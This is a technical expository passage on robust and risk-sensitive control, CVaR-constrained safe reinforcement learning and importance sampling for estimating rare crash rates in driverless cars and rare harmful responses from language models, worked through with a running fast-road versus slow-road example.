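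In *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, Whittle (1981) introduced a risk-aversion parameter, the counterpart of θ. Whittle also proved a modified version of the *separation theorem*, which lets an engineer treat estimating the state and controlling it as separate problems.

Robust control developed alongside this work. Its best-known form, H-infinity control, uses no probabilities and treats disturbances as unknown signals of limited energy. Dupuis, James and Petersen trace interest in connecting the two fields to work by Glover and Doyle in 1988. One of Petersen's lemmas helps explain the connection. Shifting the mean of standard normal noise by a vector m produces a KL divergence of half the squared length of m, so a limit on KL divergence works like a limit on the energy of a disturbance.

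In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) define an uncertainty set of all noise distributions within a KL limit of the assumed one, and seek the controller that minimises the worst expected cost over that set. In the solution described in Petersen's overview, a Lagrange multiplier replaces the limit with a penalty per nat of KL divergence. The designer solves the risk-sensitive problem for each penalty and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case bound. The limit can also grow with the size of the state and the control, which allows for larger model errors during violent manoeuvres. Petersen acknowledges that designers often enlarge the uncertainty set to make the problem solvable, and that this may make the controller too conservative.

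A limit on the KL of a whole run permits much less error than the same limit on each step. Suppose the car makes 1,000 independent trips on the fast road. If the KL over all the trips together is at most 0.01, the worst crash rate is about 8 in a million and the total expected cost is at most about 8,200. If each trip has its own limit of 0.01, the total expected cost can reach 1.57 million. *Distributionally Robust LQG control under Distributed Uncertainty* (2023) studies the case with a limit at every step and finds that the best controller is again risk-sensitive, with a θ that varies over time. Robust Markov decision processes extend step-by-step uncertainty sets to general planning problems.

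In continuous time, KL divergence is finite for only some kinds of model error. Dupuis, James and Petersen prove that a risk-sensitive controller can keep a system stable if the model's error in the average motion is not too large, as when a car meets a steady crosswind that the model omits. But if the strength of the random fluctuations differs at all from the model's, as with gustier wind, the divergence is infinite and the result no longer guarantees stability. They suggest replacing the design model with a broader one that allows for such fluctuations.

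Economists took up these methods to describe people who distrust their own models. The QuantEcon online lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* credits Hansen and co-authors with reinterpreting exponential costs in 1999 as a preference for robustness. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) shows that, under suitable conditions, three kinds of decision maker make the same choices: one who is unusually averse to risk, one whose beliefs are slanted towards bad outcomes, and one who plays against a malevolent opponent who alters the probabilities. An observer who sees a car take the slow road therefore cannot tell whether its designers feared crashes or doubted the model.

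### Risk-sensitive costs under two models

The KL guarantee bounds the true *mean* cost. A planner may also want a bound on the true entropic risk, and a KL limit may not provide one, because a KL neighbourhood can contain heavy-tailed truths whose entropic risk is infinite. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, extend the identity to cover this case. With D_α defined as before, their inequality for two levels of caution β < γ is

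(1/β) log E_P[exp(βC)] ≤ (1/γ) log E_Q[exp(γC)] + D_α(P||Q)/γ

where β is positive and α = γ/(γ − β). The true entropic risk at one level of caution is at most the model's entropic risk at a higher level, plus a charge for the divergence. As β approaches zero, α approaches 1 and the KL guarantee returns.

In the running example, let β be 0.000005 and γ be 0.00001, so that α is 2, and let D₂ be 0.01. The true entropic risk at β is then at most 2,180 + 1,000 = 3,180. At the highest crash rate this divergence allows, about 101 in a million, the true entropic risk would be 2,960. The bound is therefore fairly tight, but it is far above the model's own entropic risk at β, which is only 29.

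For the probability of an event, the inequality gives the Rényi bound quoted earlier for rare events and a matching lower bound. Atar and colleagues illustrate both with a model in which a randomly wandering path has a 63 in a million chance of exceeding 4 within one unit of time. The real path may also drift at a rate of up to 0.1 in either direction. With the best choice of order, the bounds on the true probability are 41 and 98 in a million. Constant drifts of −0.1 and 0.1 give probabilities of 42 and 94 in a million, so the bounds are nearly tight here.

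### Worst cases for other distances

Each distance gives its own formula for the highest expected cost within ε of the model. The table applies the formulas at ε = 0.01 to the usual crash and to a crash that is 100 times rarer and 100 times worse. The model's mean cost is 1 in both cases.

| Uncertainty set | Highest expected cost | Usual crash | Rarer, worse crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε × highest cost, plus the model's cost after removing its cheapest ε of probability | 10,001 | 1,000,001 |
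| Forward KL | lowest value over θ of entropic risk + ε/θ | 1,572 | 95,500 |
| Wasserstein, d = 10 | lowest value over λ of λε + E_Q[max over y of (C(y) − λd(X, y))] | 1,001 | 100,001 |
| Chi-square | mean + √(ε × variance) | 101 | 1,001 |
| Log-ratio | at most e^ε × mean, for costs of zero or more | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With total variation, the opponent moves a probability of ε from the outcomes with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. The worst-case expected loss depends on the highest possible loss and hardly at all on its probability under the model. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite.

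The chi-square formula follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The change in expected cost is the average under Q of (P/Q − 1)(C − mean), which cannot exceed √(χ² × variance). The bound is exact if the P that attains it has no negative probabilities, which is true in this example. The variance here is about 1,000,000, so the worst case is 1 + √(0.01 × 1,000,000) = 101. A chi-square planner therefore in effect adds a penalty for the standard deviation of cost.

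In the Wasserstein formula, λ is a penalty per unit of distance. The opponent moves an outcome X to y only if this raises the planner's cost by more than the penalty for the move. When crashes are 10 metres from every ordinary trip, a penalty of 100,000 per metre is just enough to deter the opponent from turning ordinary trips into crashes, and the formula gives 100,000 × 0.01 + 1 = 1,001. In effect, the planner replaces the cost of each outcome with the worst cost nearby, minus a penalty for distance, so it is averse to near misses.

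Total variation counts a shift in probability the same whether the model gave the outcome a high probability or none. A developer who uses it to evaluate a model that omits a rare crash will therefore measure only a small error. But a planner who uses it to define an uncertainty set has to plan for crashes even if the model gave them zero probability, because the set includes models that shift probability to them.

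This severity need not lead to safer choices. If the designer treats a crash as possible on the slow road too, even though the model gives it no probability there, the worst case is 10,001 on the fast road and about 10,005 on the slow one. Both roads receive the same extra crash probability, but the slow road's ordinary loss of 5 makes its worst case higher, so the planner takes the fast road. If the designer rules out crashes on the slow road, its worst case is 5 and the planner chooses it. The decision depends on which outcomes the designer lists as possible and barely on the probabilities the model has learned.

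### Whether such planners are too cautious

Critics object that planning for the worst case gives too much weight to implausible models. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, accept that the analysis may be of little use to the decision maker if the set of possible errors is too large. Christopher Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, regards the worst-case approach as a shortcut that can imply beliefs the decision maker would reject if they were spelled out. If the decision maker applies the approach separately to each of a series of choices, those choices may not fit any single set of beliefs, and the decision maker can then accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money.

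One reply is to set θ so that the worst-case model remains believable. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, suggest using statistical tests to do this, so that the planner guards against models that the data could not easily rule out. At θ = 0.00002, the worst-case model has crashes on 99.8 per cent of fast trips, which a single safe trip would practically refute. After 100,000 crash-free trips, the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate is 30 in a million. Setting θ to 0.0000034 makes this the worst-case rate. The fast road's entropic risk is then 8.5, and the planner takes the slow road. After 600,000 crash-free trips, the limit is five in a million. With θ reset to match, the entropic risk falls to 2.5 and the planner takes the fast road. This amount of caution seems sensible, and it decreases as evidence accumulates.

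Hansen and Sargent also separate two kinds of doubt. A planner may trust each of several candidate models but not the weights it has given them, or it may suspect that the models themselves are wrong. In the earlier case, the crash rate is one in a million with probability 0.999 and one in 100 with probability 0.001, so the expected cost is about 11. At θ = 0.00001, doubting only the weights raises this to 11.5, while doubting the models as well raises it to about 21,700. Much apparent overcaution may therefore come from applying unlimited doubt to parts of the model that are well understood.

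*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) proposes a related remedy of ruling out some distributions in advance and applying the KL penalty only to the rest. If the designer is confident that the crash rate is at most one in 10,000, the penalised worst case at θ = 0.00002 falls from 309,000 to 82. The planner still takes the slow road but would no longer accept a loss of tens of thousands to avoid a tiny risk.

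These replies do not fully answer Sims's other objection, that robust planners tend to guard against minor errors that are easy to analyse and ignore major ones that are harder to analyse. The monetary policy studies he criticised allowed for uncertainty in the coefficients of simplified models, but they all left out the lower limit of zero on interest rates, and therefore the danger of a deflationary spiral that a central bank could not stop. A driving model that carefully calibrates uncertainty about tyre grip but omits black ice has the same fault. Sims would use worst-case calculations to help assess uncertainty, but not to replace that assessment. That seems right when the model may leave out the greatest danger.

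## Safe reinforcement learning: limits on expected cost and on the worst cases

A robust planner still adds danger and inconvenience together in one cost, so its designer has to decide beforehand how much delay a crash is worth. Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps the two apart. The agent earns rewards for doing its task and incurs separate costs for unsafe events. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, give the usual formulation, a *constrained Markov decision process*:

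maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R and J_C are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs under the policy π, and b is the limit on J_C. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, write that this formulation is becoming standard practice because designers don't have to search for a good balance between safety and performance. They warn that the expected cost can hide prohibitively large costs in the tail of the cost distribution.

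### Limits on expected cost

A limit on expected cost, like minimising expected cost, treats a million scrapes costing 1 each the same as one crash costing a million. A limit of 5 per trip allows five scrapes on every trip or a crash on five trips in a million.

Training algorithms commonly enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, the weight given to cost relative to reward. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − b), and λ rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls towards zero when it is below. Suppose the true crash rate is one in 10,000, so that the expected cost of 100 is twenty times the limit. As in the training of the world model, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 trips contain no crash, and λ falls after each of them. When a batch contains one crash, its average cost is 1,000 and λ jumps. Over enough batches the jumps outweigh the falls, but if a run ends before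 the first crash, its measured cost is zero and the policy appears to meet the limit.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Many researchers therefore limit the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. (This α is unrelated to the order of a Rényi divergence.) For a cost C under the model Q, it equals

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of (z + E_Q[max(C − z, 0)]/α)

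The best z is the cost that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. CVaR also has a dual form as a worst case over models:

CVaR_α(C) = max of E_P[C] over all P with P(x) ≤ Q(x)/α for every outcome x

CVaR at level α equals the highest expected cost possible when any outcome may be up to 1/α times as likely as the model predicts. The expected cost is highest when the probabilities of the worst outcomes are multiplied by 1/α until they sum to one, which leaves only the worst fraction α. A planner that minimises CVaR at 1 per cent therefore guards against the model understating the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 100. In the terms used earlier, this is a one-sided limit of log 100, or 4.6, on the log-ratio.

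The table applies this to the fast road, with the usual crash cost of 1,000,000.

| Worst fraction α | CVaR if q is one in a million | CVaR if q is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 1 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At 1 per cent, the CVaR is 100, a ten-thousandth of the cost of a crash, because the worst 1 per cent of a million trips is 10,000 trips, of which one is a crash and 9,999 are uneventful. A tail measure can therefore give little weight to an event that is much rarer than its level. Here the planner still chooses the slow road, which has a CVaR of 5 at every level. But if the model gives a crash a probability of one in a billion, the planner takes the fast road unless α is below 0.02 per cent.

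CVaR also averages within the tail, so a limit of 100 at the 1 per cent level permits both one crash in a million trips and a scrape with a cost of 100 on every hundredth trip. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the opponent can only multiply probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. If the model omits the crash, its CVaR is zero at every level.

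### Training under a CVaR limit

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (*WCSAC*), a widely used algorithm for this problem. It adds a safety critic, a network that predicts future costs, to the existing Soft Actor Critic method. When the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit, the algorithm puts more weight on safety. Yang and colleagues report that it controls risk better than methods that limit only the expected cost.

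The critic estimates the mean and variance of future cost and treats the cost as normally distributed, as *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, explains. CVaR then has a simple formula:

mean + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) × standard deviation

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At 1 per cent, the multiplier of the standard deviation is 2.67. The fast road's cost has mean 1 and standard deviation 1,000, so the formula gives 2,666 when the actual CVaR is 100. At a level of one in a million, it gives about 4,950 when the actual figure is 1,000,000. For a rare crash, the normal approximation is thus too cautious at moderate levels and far too optimistic at extreme ones. In their 2022 follow-up, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate the safety cost. They also try estimating the quantiles of cost directly, which makes the agent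 more conservative and gives good control of risk in complex environments.

Researchers often test such algorithms at very mild levels. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) runs WCSAC at α = 0.9, which it calls almost risk-neutral, because that setting performed best. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) uses α = 0.5. At these levels, a rare crash counts only 1.1 or 2 times as much as it does in the mean, so we can learn little from the results about how the algorithms handle catastrophes.

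*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC's safety weight depends on the critic's estimate, so the penalty is too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Its algorithm instead sets the weight from the CVaR of the costs observed in training episodes. This removes one source of error, but this CVaR also leaves out crashes if no training episode contained one.

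*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses excessive caution during exploration. It adds a second policy that collects data and favours actions whose reward could plausibly be high and whose CVaR could plausibly be low. Assuming the best about unfamiliar actions is reasonable in a simulator but would be dangerous on a real road.

### Learning only from failures

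A common way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst fraction α. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems. This method wastes data, since a batch of 400 episodes at α = 1 per cent leaves only four to learn from. It can also make the algorithm ignore good strategies, a problem they call *blindness to success*.

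They demonstrate the second problem in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at 5 per cent. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5 per cent. In most training steps, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the target, and all of them scored −32, so the algorithm had no differences between them to learn from.

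Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches don't help the algorithm escape. Suppose the worst 25 per cent of returns are identical, the algorithm learns from the worst 5 per cent, and each batch has 400 episodes. The probability of escaping within a million steps is then below one in ten million.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from all episodes, and lowers α to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad returns and makes them more frequent. The algorithm then weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With the gradual lowering of α alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone, the algorithm still ignored successful episodes.

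In a driving task, the agent followed an erratic car for 30 seconds. That car chose an action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2 per cent chance of braking hard each time. At α = 1 per cent, CeSoR lowered the CVaR of cost by 28 per cent compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that happened under the risk-neutral policy. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral one even when judged by CVaR.

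About 4 per cent of episodes in this task contain hard braking, but a one-in-a-million hazard would have an 82 per cent chance of never appearing in 500 batches of 400 ordinary episodes. The sampler could make it appear only if the designer had listed it among the conditions the sampler controls. Greenberg and colleagues also limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. If the sampler raised the frequency of a one-in-a-million condition to one in ten, the correct weight would be 0.00001, but the limit would raise it to 0.2. Training would then give the hazard 20,000 times its correct weight.

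### Step-by-step planning for CVaR

Planners usually solve long problems by working backwards one step at a time. This is harder for CVaR than for an average, because how cautious the agent should be at each step depends on the costs it has already incurred and on what would have happened if events had gone differently. A popular method from 2015 adds the current risk level to the state and updates it after every step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can fail no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

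Their counterexample has one decision and α = 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it receives 10.

- With the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0.
- With the gamble, the agent receives −50 with overall probability 0.2, and payments of 10 fill the other 0.3 of the worst half. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

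The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the step-by-step method gives 4. In the dual form, an opponent distributes extra probability between the two starting states after seeing the agent's policy. The step-by-step method instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the opponent distributed the probability. When the opponent chooses optimally, the gamble and the sure 0 look equally good, but an agent that picks the gamble actually gets −14.

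The error is unsafe because the method overestimates how well the agent will do in bad cases. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that rely on the method, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that instead include the accumulated reward in the state remain correct, but they have to handle an unbounded range of values.

Godbout and Durand trace the failure to inconsistent requirements on how the opponent's budget passes from one step to the next. They also prove that in some environments no single policy of this kind can be optimal at every starting risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. A car with an adjustable caution setting may therefore need a different policy for each setting.

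### Safe agents trained inside a world model

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, the agent described earlier that learns from imagined trajectories. Its world model predicts a cost as well as a reward at every step. In one version, the agent plans as it acts. It imagines many sequences of actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit and refines the most rewarding of the rest. If too few are within the limit, it refines those with the lowest predicted cost instead. Another version trains a policy in advance on imagined 15-step trajectories, using a multiplier to penalise predicted cost.

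Huang and colleagues tested these agents in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach a target without hitting obstacles. After two million training steps on five tasks with camera input, the version trained in advance earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, but had 94.3 per cent lower costs. Costs depended strongly on the size of the world model's internal state and on how well it learned to reconstruct observations, which suggests that better predictions of dangerous states made the agent safer.

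This is a large reduction in ordinary collisions, but the evaluation was too short to reliably detect rare ones. Each evaluation consisted of ten episodes of 1,000 steps. If all ten are free of collisions, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of episodes contain a collision. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step would be absent from 99 per cent of such evaluations.

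The limit also applies to expected cost inside the model. In the version trained in advance, both the policy and the multiplier depend on imagined costs, so if the model omits a hazard, neither responds to it. The version that combines online planning with a multiplier is safer in this respect because it updates the multiplier from real episodes. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy in a DreamerV3 model learned entirely from recorded data. This avoids crashes during training, but it also means that no new driving data can correct the model's errors.

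### What a model has to match

A world model can be useful for planning without reproducing every detail of reality. A model is *value-equivalent* if every policy has the same expected return in it as in the real environment, so a policy that maximises expected return in the model also does so in reality. The policy-aware simulators described earlier have a similar aim, since they minimise the largest error in any policy's value. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that value equivalence is not enough for planning under risk.

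Their example has one state and two actions. One action always gives zero reward. The other also gives zero reward on average, but with γ = 0.5 its total return is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give zero reward is value-equivalent to the real environment. At the 5 per cent level, the risky action's CVaR is −1.9 in reality and 0 in the model, so a cautious planner using the model has no reason to avoid it.

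The same thing can happen when a model replaces the fast road's one-in-a-million crash with a certain toll of 1, which leaves the average exactly right. The fast road's CVaR at 1 per cent is then 1 in the model but 100 in reality, so a planner using the model prefers the fast road to the slow road, whose CVaR is 5.

Kastner and colleagues prove that planning with a value-equivalent model is guaranteed to be optimal only when the objective depends on the mean return alone. A model that reproduces the whole distribution of returns for every policy is sufficient for optimal planning under any risk measure. Such a model is too hard to learn in practice, so they propose training the model to match a few chosen statistics of the return, such as its mean and second moment. Planning is then optimal for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics.

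They compared the approaches in three small environments, with 20 trained models of each kind. Policies planned in models that matched the first two moments had a better CVaR at 50 per cent than those planned in value-equivalent models. In an option-trading task with only 10,000 interactions, adding their model to an existing risk-sensitive algorithm improved results at every level below about 80 per cent. The advantage of their model over one trained by maximum likelihood grew as they added irrelevant variables, which the maximum-likelihood model also had to learn.

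A distribution's mean and variance do not determine its CVaR, though, so the guarantee doesn't cover these experiments. At the 1 per cent level, the fast road has a CVaR of 100, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of 2,666. A designer worried about rare crashes would do better to choose statistics that include the crash probability, which has to come from data or from knowledge of the road.

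### Robust planning over many steps

In a *robust Markov decision process*, an opponent picks the next-state distribution after every action, from all those within ε of the model's. The value of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of (r(s, a) + γ × min over P of PV)

where r is the reward and PV is again the average value of the next state under P. Because the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, a planner can solve this equation step by step, much as it would an ordinary planning problem.

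Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this takes. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample every action in every state equally often. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and η the accepted shortfall in worst-case value. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is as follows.

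- Ordinary planning needs SA/((1 − γ)³η²).
- Robust planning with total variation needs SA/((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, ε) η²), which is never more than ordinary planning.
- Robust planning with chi-square needs at most SA(1 + ε)/((1 − γ)⁴η²).

With γ = 0.99, robust planning takes a tenth as many samples as ordinary planning when the total variation is 0.1, but 100 times as many when the chi-square divergence is about 1. Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the chi-square case. For very large chi-square sets, the number of samples required grows in proportion to ε.

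Total variation needs less data partly because the opponent can send the agent to the worst state with probability ε at every step. This limits the difference in value between the best and worst states to 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is about 9 in this example instead of 100, so errors about later steps matter less.

The running example illustrates the other part. Suppose a developer estimates the crash rate from 10,000 trips and then computes the worst-case cost at ε = 0.01. If the true rate is one in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance of no crash in those trips and almost a 1 per cent chance of exactly one.

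| Distance | Worst case with the true rate | Estimate after no crash | Estimate after one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10,001 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Chi-square | 101 | 0 | 1,100 |

The total variation estimate is accurate whether or not the data include a crash, because it hardly depends on the crash rate. Chi-square makes better use of the crash probability, but a single crash can completely change the variance of cost used in its estimate, so estimating its worst case takes far more data.

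Fitting a crash onto the reward scale again requires many samples. With η set to 0.0004, the difference in discounted value between the two roads, the formula for ordinary planning gives about six trillion samples of every action in every state. For a developer who has only a fixed dataset, Shi and colleagues replace SA with 1/μ, where μ is the fraction of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair.

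## Estimating the probability of a rare failure directly

A developer who can specify the failure to avoid can estimate its probability without bounding the error of the whole model. For example, they can simulate trips and count crashes. This is slow when crashes are rare, but statisticians have much faster methods, which researchers now apply to driverless cars and language models.

### Importance sampling

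*Importance sampling* replaces the model Q with a distribution G under which the failure is common, then corrects for the change:

1. Simulate n trips from G.
2. Give each trip x that ends in a crash the value Q(x)/G(x), and every other trip the value 0.
3. Average the n values.

If G makes some kind of crash 1,000 times as likely as Q does, each such crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The expected result is the sum of G(x) × Q(x)/G(x) over all crashes, which is the sum of Q(x), or q. This holds for any G that can produce every crash possible under Q.

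In the earlier example of the bend, the car crashes if its speed is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of one in a million. Let G be the same normal distribution with its mean moved up to the crash threshold. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measures difficulty as the variance of one trip's value divided by the square of the crash probability q. For plain sampling this is (1 − q)/q.

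| Method | Share of trips that crash | Variance / q² | Trips for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 million |
| Importance sampling | 1 in 2 | 5.4 | 540 |

The ideal G is Q_A, which is Q restricted to crashes. Every simulated trip then has the value q, so a single trip gives the exact answer, but calculating that value requires knowing q in advance. When G is not ideal, the number of samples needed depends on how far it is from Q_A. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes roughly exp(KL(Q_A||G)) samples. For plain sampling the divergence is log(1/q), or 13.8, which gives a million samples. For the shifted distribution it is 1.6, which gives about five. Forward KL penalizes errors about crashes more heavily here than in earlier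 sections because it averages over crashes alone, which removes the factor p that reduced the penalty there.

An average can still mislead if a few kinds of crash have very large weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with an exact condition. As the problem changes, for example as the event becomes rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if Q_A(x)/(n G(x)) tends to zero for crashes x drawn from Q_A. In plain sampling, Q_A(x)/G(x) is always 1/q, so the expected number of crashes, nq, has to grow without limit.

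### A confident underestimate

Suppose a car that enters the bend more than 4 standard deviations below the mean speed also crashes, because the traffic behind runs into it. The probability of a slow crash is then 32 in a million, and the total crash probability is about 33 in a million. A developer who has thought only of speeding uses the same G as before. Each simulated trip then has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being a slow crash, so a test of 10,000 trips will practically never contain one. The developer reports a crash rate of one in a million with a standard error of about 2 per cent, although the model's own rate is 33 times higher.

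Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They point out that the estimator is still unbiased and that the usual diagnostics don't reveal a problem. The average over endless repetitions would be correct, but only because an almost impossible trip would eventually contribute a value of more than ten trillion.

The remedy is to centre part of G on the most likely version of each kind of failure. Developers often search for these automatically, but the search can also miss one. Arief and colleagues instead train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the probability of the enclosed region, so any error overstates the probability of failure. Their guarantee assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This holds for the bend but may not hold at a junction, where a slightly faster car might get across before the truck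 arrives.

An easier precaution is to draw a tenth of the trips from Q itself, which limits every weight to 10. This offers little protection against a kind of crash that the rest of G misses, because only 1,000 of the 10,000 trips would come from Q, and the chance that any of them includes a slow crash is 3 per cent.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. In a simulator of ordinary two-lane highway traffic built from recorded driving, a simulated driverless car crashed in about one 400-metre test in 6.3 million. The researchers then trained the surrounding vehicles to make a risky manoeuvre, such as cutting in, when it was most likely to lead to a crash.

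The weight of a test is the product of the probability ratios for every manoeuvre at every time step. If all the vehicles behaved unusually all the time, this product would vary enormously between tests. Feng and colleagues therefore let only one selected vehicle depart from normal behaviour, and only at critical moments, which makes all the other ratios equal 1. They also trained the traffic only on critical moments. In a related task, where the aim was to provoke crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

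The car crashed in about one test in 310 in the more dangerous traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. This was only about a tenth of the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the weights vary, and it took about 290 weighted crashes to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones. At a simulated roundabout, the reduction was 2,370-fold. With a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks, the estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million by plain sampling on each track.

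One version of the method collected its training data with the same traffic behaviour it was trying to improve. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Collecting the data with a fixed behaviour solved the problem. The final weighted crash rates agreed with plain simulation for each type of crash, within the precision of the test. But the 234 million plain tests contained only about 37 crashes, too few to confirm the rates of the less common types.

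Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as plain sampling in their simulator. The simulator varies the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but omits conditions such as weather, so estimating the crash rate on black ice would need another model.

### Generating a scene and knowing its frequency

The probability of a crash is the sum, over all kinds of scene, of

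P(scene) × P(crash | scene)

where the second factor is the probability of a crash once the scene has occurred. A simulator that generates scenes on request can help estimate only the second factor. Suppose the car crashes in one of every 100 simulated encounters with a truck facing the wrong way. If such encounters happen on one trip in 10,000, they add one crash per million trips. If they happen on one trip in 100, they add 100.

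The Waymo World Model can generate such an encounter on request, but Waymo's announcement gives no frequencies for its rare scenes. The company's fleet had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and its records could supply some of these frequencies. For a scene the fleet has never encountered, the records give only an upper limit of about 1.5 occurrences per 100 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. *CrashSim*, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), transfers patterns from real crashes to ordinary traffic scenes and preserves the real proportions of crash types. A developer still needs to know the overall crash rate.

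*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures inside an existing video world model. Such a model turns random noise into a video, and the noise determines what happens in it. A user describes a failure in words, such as coffee beans spilling, and the method adjusts the noise step by step until a vision-language model judges that the video shows that failure. A penalty keeps the noise close to a typical random sample, because unusual noise tends to produce implausible videos. In tests on robot manipulation, the share of real failures that the world model also predicted rose from 54 to 94 per cent.

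Within the model, the probability of the failure is the chance that a random starting pattern leads to it. StressDream finds one such pattern but does not measure that chance. In one of the paper's tests, a toy car's steering reverses with probability 0.2 at each step, and a plan counts as dangerous if any sequence of reversals can cause a collision. A collision that requires ten particular reversals has a probability of about one in ten million, but it counts the same as one that requires a single reversal.

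Knowing that a failure is possible is enough when avoiding it requires little sacrifice. Seo and colleagues gave less weight in training to demonstrations that could fail under steering, and a robot's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent. In the running example, however, the choice between the fast and slow roads depends on whether the crash rate is above or below five in a million, which StressDream cannot determine.

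### Rare responses from language models

A language model that answers a million requests a day will fail about once a day if each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate this chance for individual requests. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

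The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Plain sampling would usually produce no failure that rare in 500 responses. But the reference values came from 10,000 plain responses per request, which would contain only one such failure on average. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the reference sample. The evidence is therefore much stronger for probabilities around one in 100 than around one in 10,000.

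Angell and colleagues use a program to decide which responses are harmful, and they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a measured failure rate of one in 10,000 could consist entirely of false alarms. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request doesn't show that a paraphrase is safe.

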